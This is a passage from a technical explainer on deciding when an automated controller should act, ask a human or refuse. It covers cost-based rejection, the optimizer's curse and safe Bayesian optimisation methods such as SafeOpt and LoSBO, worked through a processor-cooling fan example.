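The variance ceiling allows the one action certain to overheat the processor and blocks one that is practically harmless. The ceiling is well justified for a different problem. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* that, if the loss is the squared error of the prediction, a model should decline to predict when the variance exceeds the penalty for declining. That loss is zero when the model correctly predicts 90 °C, and it is the same whether the peak is 3 °C cooler or 3 °C hotter than predicted.

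The bound and the exceedance ceiling are the same condition when the distribution is normal, but they can differ for other distributions. In the earlier example of a filter that might be blocked, a gate that tolerates a 10 per cent exceedance probability would compute a bound of 74.7 °C and approve the cut, although the true probability is 20 per cent. The next section covers how to choose β without assuming a normal distribution.

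The cost rule disagrees with the exceedance ceiling about the moderate cut only because the builder chose 5 per cent without considering the costs.

### Putting a price on each response

The cost rule comes from early work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let the machine reject a character instead of guessing, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form: predict when the expected loss is below the cost of rejecting, and reject when it is above. If p is the exceedance probability, acting costs 1,000p on average and asking costs 20, so the gate should act only if

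p < 20 / 1,000 = 2 per cent.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a rule like this depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. This makes the rule less sensitive to the far tail of the distribution. For the cut of 1.5 steps, for example, both kernels gave a probability well below 2 per cent.

Errors near the threshold matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A builder who finds that the fan's model underestimates the risk of deep cuts could set a stricter threshold for those cuts alone.

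#### Adding delay and refusal

The 2 per cent threshold ignores the value of the cut itself. Suppose the cut would save electricity worth 60 points. Refusing it then costs 60. Asking costs 20 for the engineer's time and 5 for the electricity used while the controller waits. If the engineer always judges correctly, asking also loses the saving of 60 whenever the cut turns out to be dangerous. The expected costs, compared with making the cut safely at once, are:

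- act: 1,000p
- ask: 25 + 60p
- refuse: 60

Acting has the lowest expected loss when the exceedance probability is below 2.7 per cent, asking when it is between 2.7 and 58 per cent, and refusing when it is higher. The moderate cut has an exceedance probability of 2.3 per cent. Its expected loss is now 23 if the gate allows it and 26 if the gate asks first, so the gate should allow it. The gate should refuse to switch the fan off, because asking would only add to the expected loss.

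If the cut would save only 8 points, refusing loses less than the engineer's time is worth, so the gate should never ask. It should refuse whenever the exceedance probability is above 0.8 per cent.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose a cooling pump has failed and the processor has a 30 per cent chance of going above 75 °C if the controller does nothing. Moving some jobs to another machine would reduce this to 6 per cent, but a gate with a 5 per cent ceiling would block the move and leave the risk at 30 per cent. A cost rule avoids this if the builder also runs the outcome model for doing nothing and compares that option with the others.

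### Severe outcomes

If the builder sets a single penalty for exceeding the limit, a peak of 76 °C counts the same as one of 95 °C. If the damage grows with temperature, the builder can assign a penalty to each temperature and average it over the predictive distribution. But an average can hide a rare disaster. An action that always loses 10 points has the same expected penalty as one with a 0.001 per cent chance of losing a million.

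*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. It is 10 for the action that always costs 10, and 1,000 for the other action, because that action's whole expected cost of 10 comes from the worst 1 per cent of cases.

CVaR also distinguishes between actions with the same exceedance probability. Suppose two cuts each have a 2 per cent chance of passing the limit, and the peaks that pass it average 76 °C for the first cut and 95 °C for the second. If the next hottest 3 per cent of peaks average 74 °C for both, the mean of the worst 5 per cent is 74.8 °C for the first cut and 82.4 °C for the second. A ceiling of 75 °C on this mean would block only the second cut.

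For a normal distribution, the mean of the worst 5 per cent is μ + 2.06σ. For the moderate cut, this is 75.1 °C, so the cut would just fail this test, although 95 per cent of its predicted peaks are below 74.5 °C. A ceiling on CVaR is therefore equivalent to a larger β when the distribution is normal, and it adds information only when the tail has a different shape. The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to check.

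### When more evidence helps

Two cuts may be equally likely to exceed the limit but need different responses. Suppose both have a predicted peak of 72 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, so each has a 16 per cent chance of passing the limit. For the first cut, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 °C, and the rest of the spread comes from a lack of records. A few trials could show whether the cut is safe. For the second cut, the noise accounts for nearly all of the spread, so further trials would leave the risk at about 16 per cent, and the controller should propose a smaller cut or give up.

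Waiting may still help with the second cut if the random event will soon be over. If the variation comes from jobs that start around midnight, the controller can wait until they have started and predict again with the actual load.

When the spread comes from a lack of records, some trials reduce it more than others. With a Gaussian process, the program can calculate in advance how much a trial would narrow a prediction, because the variance does not depend on the trial's outcome. In the first cooling example, repeating the two-step cut would leave the standard deviation for a three-step cut at 7.4 °C without noise, while a trial of 2.5 steps would reduce it to 3.2 °C. The 2.5-step trial has an exceedance probability of 1.3 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for going straight to three steps.

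#### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much a test is expected to reduce the loss from a decision, before subtracting the loss from running the test. The controller estimates a 20 per cent chance that the air filter is blocked. The cut is safe and saves 60 points if the filter is clean, but it exceeds the limit and loses 1,000 if the filter is blocked. Acting at once has an average loss of 200 points and refusing has a loss of 60, so the gate should refuse unless it gets more information.

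If an inspection always identified the filter's state, the controller could make the cut in the 80 per cent of cases where the filter is clean and refuse in the rest. The average loss would be 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the inspection is worth up to 48 points.

A cheaper pressure sensor might be right 90 per cent of the time, whether the filter is clean or blocked. It would read "clean" in 74 per cent of cases, and the filter would in fact be blocked in 2.7 per cent of those. Acting would then cost 27 on average, which is less than the cost of refusing. After a reading of "blocked", the controller would refuse. The average cost is

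0.74 × 27 + 0.26 × 60 = 35.6,

so the reading is worth 24.4 points. If it costs 5 points, including the delay, the controller should take it.

A sensor that is right only 70 per cent of the time has no value here. Even after a reading of "clean", the chance of a blocked filter would be 9.7 per cent and the expected loss from acting would be 97, so the controller would refuse whatever the reading. With these losses, the sensor has to be right about 80 per cent of the time before it can change the decision.

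Waiting for another observation has the same kind of value, but the situation may get worse in the meantime. In one version of the simulated network that Booker and Musman studied, a sensor raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker does nothing in 90 per cent of steps, so the defender can often wait before responding openly. If a machine has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and the sensor never misses an attack, one alarm raises that chance to 34 per cent, and a second, independent alarm to 84 per cent. If the attacker moved at every step, the defender might have to respond to the first alarm.

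### Learning from the answers

Asking a person can also give the program a new training example. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies a program that checks a fallible person's decisions, such as a junior doctor's diagnoses. For each case, the program can accept the decision, replace it with its own, or pay a fee to ask an expert, and it learns the correct answer only if it asks.

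Jarrett and colleagues show that always choosing the option with the lowest immediate loss, as in the rules above, can make a system learn too slowly. If the model makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty for some kind of case, the system doesn't request the answers that would correct them. The immediate loss also doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, although only the second is a reason to expect that an answer will help with later cases.

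Suppose a program has to decide whether to delete 200 old backups and never finds out whether anyone needed them. It loses 1,000 points for deleting a needed backup, 60 for keeping a backup and 20 for asking its owner. The program estimates a 1 per cent chance that each backup is needed. Deleting a backup therefore loses 10 points on average, which is less than keeping it or asking, so a program that minimises its immediate expected loss never asks.

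Suppose the 1 per cent reflects a lack of knowledge, with a 90 per cent chance that nobody uses backups of this kind and a 10 per cent chance that one in ten is needed. Deleting all 200 then costs 2,000 on average. If a single question would reveal which is true, the program could keep the backups in the bad case, and the average cost would fall to 20 + 0.1 × 200 × 60 = 1,220. If instead each backup independently has a 1 per cent chance of being needed, an answer about one would not help predict whether the others are needed, and asking is a waste.

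Methods for *bandit problems*, in which a program learns by trying different options, do not solve this because they explore by varying their choices, and here only asking the expert produces any information. Jarrett and colleagues weigh the immediate downside of asking against the expected improvement in later predictions. They report consistent gains over other methods on several real data sets. However, they assume that the expert's answers are correct and that all mistakes are equally serious.

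### Slow, overloaded and mistaken reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes, which can greatly narrow the range in which asking is worthwhile. Suppose the engineer approves 30 per cent of the cuts that would exceed the limit and never rejects a safe one. With the same costs as before, the expected cost of asking rises from 25 + 60p to 25 + 342p, where p is the probability that the cut would exceed the limit. Asking is then the best response only when p is between 3.8 and 10 per cent, instead of between 2.7 and 58 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the gate should refuse without asking, because the engineer would approve too many dangerous cuts.

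A builder can measure whether asking a person helps by also recording the model's own answer in the cases it passes on. Palomba and colleagues score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and define the effect of asking in each such case as the person's score minus the model's. If the person was right in 80 of 100 cases and the model in 74, asking prevented a net six errors. They also cite a study of wildlife photographs in which how the system told people it had passed on a case affected their joint performance. The person's error rate may therefore change when the builder changes the message.

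Reviewers also have limited time. Booker and Musman describe security analysts who receive too many noisy alerts to assess properly, and whose hurried responses can do more harm than the attack. Delays grow quickly as reviewers near full capacity. If cases arrive at random and an engineer can handle 25 an hour on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait for an answer of 12 minutes at 20 cases an hour, and of an hour at 24. A threshold that looks right for one case can therefore overload reviewers when the gate applies it to every case.

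One solution is to limit the share of cases that go to a person. Palomba and colleagues describe systems that minimise the combined errors of the model and the person under such a limit, by sending the person the cases where they are most likely to do better than the model. These need not be the riskiest cases. If the engineer is always right, asking about a cut with a 6 per cent exceedance probability saves about 31 points compared with either acting or refusing. Asking about one with a 50 per cent probability saves only 5 points compared with refusing. If the engineer has time for just one, it should be the cut with the 6 per cent probability.

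The gate also needs a default for when nobody answers in time. If the proposed action is a cut in fan power, the default can be to keep the current setting, but with a spreading attack or a failed pump, the system may have to act by default.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

A planning program often compares many candidate actions and proposes the one with the best predicted outcome. That prediction is likely to be too optimistic, because a candidate can rank first through a favourable prediction error as well as through real merit.

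Suppose ten cuts would all lead to a peak of 76 °C, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. On average, the lowest of the ten predictions is 72.9 °C, which is 1.5 standard deviations too low. With a hundred such cuts, the lowest is 71.0 °C, or 2.5 standard deviations too low. With β at 1.64, the gate's bound would be 76.2 °C in the first case and 74.3 °C in the second, so searching for the lowest prediction can by itself bring a dangerous cut's bound below the limit. The gate has a 1.6 per cent chance of approving a given cut, but a 15 per cent chance of approving at least one of ten and an 80 per cent chance of approving at least one of a hundred.

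Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It weakens when one option is clearly better than the others. With three equally good options, the chosen one is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than its estimate, according to *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The shortfall drops to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 when they differ by three.

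The choice itself may still be sound. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the error is in the estimated value of the chosen option. When picking one of ten equally uncertain cuts, the lowest prediction is still the best guide. A gate is more vulnerable to this error because it compares the estimate with a fixed limit.

But errors are rarely independent. A Gaussian process makes similar errors for similar cuts, and an error that all candidates share does not affect which one ranks first. If half of the error variance in the example were shared, the best of ten would appear about 2.2 °C too cool instead of 3.1 °C. The shared error could still make all ten predictions wrong in the same direction.

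#### The event-world study

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players give their orders in secret and all the orders take effect together. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, they trained language models to predict the next position in the game. They use the term *event world* for a system like this, where several parties act and the records cover only part of what is going on.

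At each movement phase, an agent considered up to 32 candidate sets of orders. A model predicted the position after each, and the agent chose the candidate with the best predicted score. The score depended mainly on how many supply centres the agent would own. When the model received only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain of the chosen candidate grew with the number of candidates, but the actual gain did not. When it also received the other players' orders, choosing among ten candidates worked almost as well as choosing with the game's real rules.

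The models also overestimated how often whole plans would succeed. Success meant finishing ten phases with at least as many supply centres as at the start. In 500 games, the agent made plans inside two fine-tuned models that were given only its orders, and the models predicted that about 83 per cent would succeed. When Ni and colleagues replayed those orders under the real rules, 41 to 42 per cent succeeded, compared with 65 per cent when the agent chose its orders from the real position at each step.

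The main problem was missing information about opponents, and larger models did little to solve it. Ni and colleagues recommend predicting a range of possible moves by the other players instead of a single one. The agent experiments cover one game against computer opponents with a fixed policy, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

### Correcting for selection

The simplest correction is to divide the tolerated probability by the number of candidates, just as it is divided among the steps of a plan. This raises β to 2.58 for ten candidates and 3.29 for a hundred. In the example with peaks of 76 °C, the chance of approving at least one dangerous cut falls to about 1 per cent in both cases. The gate has to count every candidate the planner considered, including any it discarded before making a proposal.

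*Shrinkage* instead moves each estimate towards the average of the candidates. If the true peaks vary with a standard deviation of s and the predictions have errors with a standard deviation of e, the share of a candidate's apparent advantage that is likely to be real is

s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose ten cuts have an average peak of 76 °C, with s = 1 °C and e = 2 °C. The best-looking cut will typically have a predicted peak of 72.6 °C, an advantage of 3.4 °C. Only a fifth of that advantage is likely to be real, so the cut's expected peak is 75.3 °C, which is above the limit. A Gaussian process already shrinks its predictions towards the prior mean, so choosing the best prediction introduces no bias if the prior and noise settings are right. However, those settings often come from only a few records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026)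 develops a similar correction for companies that test many product changes and launch those with the best results.

In experiments reported in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the new versions were real improvements. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

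In one analysis with 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of the winners' advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6. Testing the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. None of the stricter acceptance rules Hu and Tang tried reliably produced better instructions over a whole run. But a bad instruction can be replaced in a later round, so a strict test may still be useful for an action that could destroy a processor.

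Fresh data must be independent of the search. If the planner keeps proposing candidates until one passes the second test, that test becomes part of the selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction also depends on whether the goal is to find the best option or to estimate the value of the chosen one. For a gate, the goal is to estimate the chosen option's value.

Checking the chosen action with a second model may not reveal that its predicted benefit is too high. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities when no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate a policy's benefit, still estimated gains of around 60 per cent. They also prove that such false gains can remain even when the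 models are accurate on held-out data and separate halves of the records are used to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

Two models can share the same bias. Many methods pull their predictions towards a default value where data are scarce, as the Gaussian process did when it predicted 60 °C for the untried five-step cut. Two such models, fitted to separate records of small cuts, would both predict about 60 °C, and a planner looking for low temperatures would choose the five-step cut every time. Bastani and colleagues therefore prefer to evaluate policies by applying inverse-propensity weights to data from randomised decisions. This method does not rely on a model's predictions, but its estimates can be very imprecise when there are many possible actions.

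## Guaranteed bounds and cautious trials of new actions

If a bound holds for every action at once, it still holds for the action the planner picks, however many candidates it compared. For example, if every action's true temperature is below its bound, the chosen action's temperature is too. Researchers have proved such bounds for Gaussian processes and use them to let machines try new settings while staying within the range that should be safe. The bounds depend on a number that describes how complicated the unknown function can be, and so far nobody has found a reliable way to derive that number from engineering knowledge.

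### Averages over functions and bounds for one function

The usual interval from a Gaussian process is Bayesian. It treats the curve that relates cuts to temperatures as a random draw from the prior, so its 95 per cent coverage is an average over the curves that the prior allows. Suppose a company runs a thousand kinds of processor whose curves are distributed as the prior assumes. The 95 per cent interval for a three-step cut will contain the true value for about 950 of them. For the other 50, it may miss nearly every time the trials are repeated. For example, if one processor's curve bends sharply just beyond two steps, repeating the trials at one and two steps gives almost the same wrong interval.

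A controller usually has only one processor to protect. A *frequentist* bound therefore treats the function as fixed but unknown, and only the noise as random. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every action x, after every trial,

and this must be true whichever function in a permitted class is the real one. The multiplier β has to be larger than the familiar 1.64 or 2 because the statement covers all actions and all times, and because it makes no use of the fact that some functions are more plausible than others.

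### The multiplier from 2010 to 2021

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this form in 2010, for noise of limited size. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it in 2017. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the newer version has smaller constants and allows normally distributed noise. Its multiplier is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

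where γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any set of trials of the same size could have revealed about the function. It is hard to calculate, and it makes the bound wider than necessary if the actual trials were less informative.

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues replaced γ with a quantity calculated from the trials that actually took place:

β = B + R√(log det(K + λ̄I) − 2 log δ).

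K is the matrix of kernel values between the recorded actions, and I is the identity matrix. The modeller chooses δ, the permitted probability that the bound fails anywhere. λ is the noise variance entered in the Gaussian process, and λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. B is an upper limit on the *function norm*, a measure of the size and complexity of f. The 2024 paper includes further factors of λ, which all equal 1 in the cooling example.

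For the two cooling records, with R = 1, δ = 0.01 and an assumed B of 2, the determinant of K + I is about 6,520 and its logarithm is 8.8. The other term, −2 log 0.01, is 9.2. The 2021 formula therefore gives a multiplier of 2 + √(8.8 + 9.2), or about 6.2, while the 2017 formula would give 6.5. The gap is wider when the same action is tried repeatedly. For twenty trials of the same cut, the 2021 formula gives 6.1, while the 2017 formula gives at least 8.0 if the controller could have chosen any cut from zero to five steps.

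| Cut | Predicted mean | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (tried) | 62.0 °C | 64.0 °C | 68.2 °C |
| 1.5 steps | 64.4 °C | 68.2 °C | 76.3 °C |
| 2 steps (tried) | 65.9 °C | 67.9 °C | 72.1 °C |
| 3 steps | 64.2 °C | 79.1 °C | 110.7 °C |

The cut of 1.5 steps had a negligible exceedance probability under the Gaussian process, but it fails with the guaranteed multiplier.

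Most of the multiplier, 4.2 out of 6.2, is an allowance for noise. It is large because the formula must remain valid when each trial depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in any search. Fiedler and colleagues also give a bound for trials planned in advance with independent noise. The largest possible error is then

Bσ(x) + R‖w‖√(N + 2√(N log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)),

where N is the number of records and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights that the Gaussian process gives them. For the cut of 1.5 steps, this is 3.8 + 3.2 = 7.0 °C, so the upper bound is 71.4 °C and the cut passes. A builder who can fix the first few trials beforehand therefore gets a much tighter bound from the same readings. It covers every action, but only for that one set of records.

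### What the function norm means

In the cooling example, the norm applies to the difference between f and the prior mean of 60 °C. If this difference is a weighted sum of kernel curves centred on some actions, with weights **α**, its norm is √(**α**ᵀK**α**), where K contains the kernel values between the centres. A single kernel curve with a height of 20 °C has a norm of 2.

Changes over short distances make the norm larger. A curve that is 10 °C above the prior mean at both one and two steps can have a norm of 1.1. A curve that is 10 °C above it at one step and 10 °C below it at two must have a norm of at least 2.3.

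Limiting the norm to B keeps the function within B prior standard deviations of the prior mean and, with the squared-exponential kernel, keeps its slope from exceeding Bs/ℓ. Setting B to 2 therefore assumes that the underlying peak stays between 40 and 80 °C for every cut and changes by at most 20 °C per step. If a deep cut led to 90 °C, B would have to be at least 3.

The table's guaranteed bound for three steps is 110.7 °C, although the assumption behind it already rules out anything above 80 °C. The cut of 1.5 steps would pass only if B were 1.3 or less. But then no cut could heat the processor beyond about 73 °C, and the controller would not need a gate.

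Data can show that a choice of B is too low, but not that it is high enough. If the two readings were exact, the simplest curve through them would have a norm of 0.63, so B would have to be at least that large. If the reading at two steps were 80 °C instead of 66 °C, the minimum would be 2.4, and the builder would know that 2 was too low. But the readings don't rule out a sharp rise between or beyond them, which could require a larger B.

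#### When the kernel is wrong

The norm also depends on the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues tested how the choice of kernel affects the band, using 50 artificial functions with a norm of 2 and drawing 10,000 sets of 50 noisy readings for each. With the correct kernel and δ at 1 per cent, the multiplier was about 4.5, not far above the constants practitioners use, and the band contained the whole function every time. With a length scale of 0.5 instead of the true 0.2, the band failed more often than the permitted 1 per cent for 6 of the 50 functions.

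Too short a length scale is safer than too long a one, because it allows more complicated functions. The 2021 paper concludes that the bound holds unchanged when the length scale is too short. But the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length scale. With one input, the norm can grow by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio between the two length scales. If the true length scale is three steps and the modeller uses one, B may have to be 1.7 times as large.

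Fiedler and colleagues also derive a bound that remains valid despite a limited error in the kernel. It contained the true function in every repetition of the failed test, but the band was about 95 units wide on average, even though the functions' norm limits their values to between −2 and 2.

### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best action while keeping every trial on the right side of a limit. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Besides the Gaussian process and its multiplier, it uses a *Lipschitz constant*, L, the most that the outcome can change per unit of distance between two actions. For the fan, with a limit on high temperatures, the method works as follows:

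1. Start from a set of actions known to be safe.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for every action. When new data would widen an interval, keep the narrower one.
3. Enlarge the safe set. An action joins if the upper bound of some action already in the set, plus L times the distance between them, is at most 75 °C.
4. Within the safe set, mark the actions that could still turn out to be the best.
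5. Also mark the actions that could enlarge the set, which are those where a result at the favourable end of the interval would make at least one new action safe.
6. Try the marked action with the widest interval, record the outcome and go back to step 2.

Suppose the engineers are sure that no extra step raises the peak by more than 10 °C. The upper bound at one step is 68.2 °C, so cuts within 0.68 steps of it in either direction are also safe. At two steps the bound is 72.1 °C, and the safe distance is 0.29 steps. The safe set then runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 steps, except for a small gap near 1.7. It includes the cut of 1.5 steps, where the peak is at most 68.2 + 5 = 73.2 °C.

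A variant popular in robotics leaves out L and accepts any action whose own upper bound is within the limit. It would still reject 1.5 steps, and would also reject anything beyond about 2.14 steps. If the controller then tried 2.1 steps and measured 66.4 °C, the boundary would move only to about 2.22 steps, so reaching three steps would take many trials.

If the multiplier and L are right, every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the search eventually finds the best action it can reach. It may never reach a better action on the far side of a dangerous region. The original method uses the same function for the goal and the safety limit. For example, a treatment might have to maximise a patient's comfort without letting it fall below a minimum. Later versions use separate functions for the goal and the limits, which the fan example requires.

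According to Stenger and colleagues, a 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues brought safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. Researchers have since used SafeOpt and related methods to tune quadrotors, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation.

### Constants in place of the proven multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They accept that many of these applications worked well in practice, but the theoretical guarantee no longer applied. Users also can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the errors would be the violations the method is supposed to prevent.

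To see how much this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for an average of 27 per cent of data sets. The failure rate varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The test is hard because a norm of 10 lets a function differ from the prior mean by up to ten prior standard deviations.

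A function that leaves the band somewhere does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The last column shows how much of the distance between the safety limit and the best possible value the search had covered by the end:

| Multiplier | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation | Violations for the worst function | Final result |
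|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The paper's figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 is for the worst of the 100 functions. The average is far lower, at 4 per cent, but a user has one function and cannot know in advance whether it is a bad one. The same problem appears in the second row, where the average is within the 1 per cent that the formula was set to allow, but more than 13 per cent of runs were unsafe for one function.

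Choosing a very high norm for safety can also keep the program from starting. With twice the correct value, the program could not start in two-thirds of the runs because its bounds were too wide. Even with the correct norm, it could not start in almost a third of the runs.

#### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Mathematicians describe the norm in several ways. For some kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillations. Fiedler and colleagues review these descriptions and find none that turns ordinary knowledge about a machine into a number. An engineer may know the hottest temperature a processor can reach or how quickly it can heat up, but a curve can stay within both limits and still have a very large norm. Numerical methods can approach the norm of a known function from below, but a safety limit needs an upper bound.

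*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that methods of this type are safe in practice as long as safety relies on a numerical limit on the norm. The objection applies equally to a gate that checks someone else's proposals, because the norm enters the formula for β directly.

### A limit on the slope instead

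Their alternative is *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation*, or LoSBO. It judges safety from L and from E, the largest possible size of the noise, and ignores the Gaussian process's bounds for this purpose. A cut x is safe if, for at least one earlier trial with cut xᵢ and measured peak yᵢ,

yᵢ + E + L|x − xᵢ| ≤ 75 °C.

The bound holds because the underlying temperature at xᵢ is at most yᵢ + E and can rise by at most L|x − xᵢ| between xᵢ and x. If E and L are correct, no trial is unsafe, so there is no δ to choose.

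The Gaussian process still decides which of the safe actions to try next. A wrong length scale or a poorly chosen β can now slow the search but cannot make it dangerous, and the user can adjust both during the search. However, Fiedler and colleagues could not carry over SafeOpt's proof that the search finds the best reachable action, and they suspect that their search sometimes misses it.

With L at 10 °C per step and E at 3 °C, the measured peak of 66 °C at two steps allows cuts of up to 2.6 steps. The rule is less cautious than the guaranteed multiplier under comparable assumptions. Setting B to 2 implied a slope of at most 20 °C per step. If L is set to that slope, the upper bound at 1.5 steps is 62 + 3 + 10 = 75 °C, just within the limit, whereas the multiplier gave 76.3 °C.

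All the bounds in this section apply to f(x), the underlying peak, not to the peak on any one occasion. Fiedler and colleagues note that, close to the limit, a noisy reading can therefore look like a violation and set off an emergency stop, and they suggest doubling E where that would be costly. The fan has a stronger reason for doubling E, because part of the noise is real heat from jobs that users happen to start. With E at 6 °C, the largest permitted cut falls to 2.3 steps, but the actual peak stays below 75 °C as well as the underlying one.

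In the test with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02 per cent of runs, and covered 91 per cent of the distance to the best value. But the researchers had calculated L from the true functions, added 10 per cent, and given the program a safe value for E. The experiment shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often an engineer's estimate would be too low.

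#### Where the slope limit comes from

Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable. They think methods that estimate L from data are unsuitable, because collecting the data already requires safe trials. Tokmak and colleagues object that L, though easier to interpret than the norm, is usually just as unknown.

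In the fan example, the measured peak temperature rose by 4 °C between cuts of one and two steps, which shows only that the slope is probably at least that steep somewhere. An engineer who took 4 °C per step as the limit would permit cuts of up to 3.5 steps. But if the fan stalls below a certain power, the temperature could jump at a cut of three steps, and no modest value of L would be right.

Engineers can nevertheless measure the slope on a test bench, look it up for similar equipment or argue about it with colleagues, which is an advantage over the norm. A builder can also write the assumption next to the gate in plain words, "one more step never adds more than 10 °C", so that whoever later replaces the heat sink knows to recheck it.

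#### More than a few settings

SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a finite list of actions, which grows quickly with the number of settings. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three settings and offer a variant of LoSBO for larger problems. Each earlier trial shows that all actions within a distance of (75 − yᵢ − E)/L from it are safe. The variant searches each of these regions separately, so it doesn't need a grid.

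A gate needs even less, because it only has to find out whether a proposal lies inside one of the regions.

### Heavier tails and noise that varies

The formulas for β assume that large disturbances are about as rare as in a normal distribution, which may not be true of the fan after a deep cut. The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues works for any noise that a program can simulate, including noise that depends on the action.

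Before adding each trial's result to the bound, the program draws noise values from the simulation and takes the largest absolute value as the limit for that trial. With the paper's settings, it draws 71 values for the first trial and 171 for the 200th. If the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance of 1, the multiplier is then roughly B plus the square root of the sum of the squared limits.

The sum grows with every trial. In the cooling example, with normal noise, the multiplier would be about 5.7 after two trials and about 30 after a hundred. The 2021 formula would give roughly 9 after a hundred trials spread between zero and five steps. Allowing any noise model therefore makes the bounds much wider in a long search, and the method still requires the function norm.

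In one test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting. The new method remained safe, while one with the standard bounds made unsafe trials. However, the comparison favors the new method, because the researchers gave the standard one a noise level of 0.00001 when the typical noise in the middle of the range was about ten thousand times larger. They also used the new method to tune a robot arm over 200 trials without a violation, but only in simulation and with normally distributed noise.

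### Actions that do not go as planned

SafeOpt assumes that the machine carries out exactly the action the program chose, but a rover that skids on sand may end up somewhere else. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends safe exploration to such cases, using a Gaussian process to learn how dangerous each state is.

In their method for a finite set of states, the robot may head for a state only if it passes three checks. The state must be within the limit. The robot must have a guaranteed way back from it to the starting set, passing only through states within the limit. And the robot must be able to reach it from its current state without risking a slip into a state that fails either of the first two checks. They tested the method in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm.

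A worn fan motor creates a similar problem. If a command to cut two steps can produce a cut of anywhere from 1.8 to 2.4 steps, and the safe set ends at 2.3, the gate should refuse the command even though a cut of exactly two steps would be safe. The controller must also be able to undo the cut before the heat builds up. Shinde and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the possible results are known. They also need a bound on the function norm, so the main objection to SafeOpt applies to their method too.

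### Replacing the norm with a sampling model

The 2026 method by Tokmak and colleagues, which forms its band from sampled functions, needs neither the norm nor a limit on the slope, but it can require a very large number of samples. For a grid of 1,000 actions, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions to give a band that would contain the true function with 90 per cent probability, at a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Only 41 of them touched the edges of the band anywhere. A newer calculation makes use of this by counting such functions after each round of sampling. It gave the same guarantee with a band based on 674 functions, after drawing 1,877 in all.

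In the pendulum test, the program adjusted two of the controller's four settings, choosing from 10,201 combinations and starting from a single combination known to be safe. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position, and the pendulum could lean no more than 45 degrees. The program found settings that greatly reduced the oscillation.

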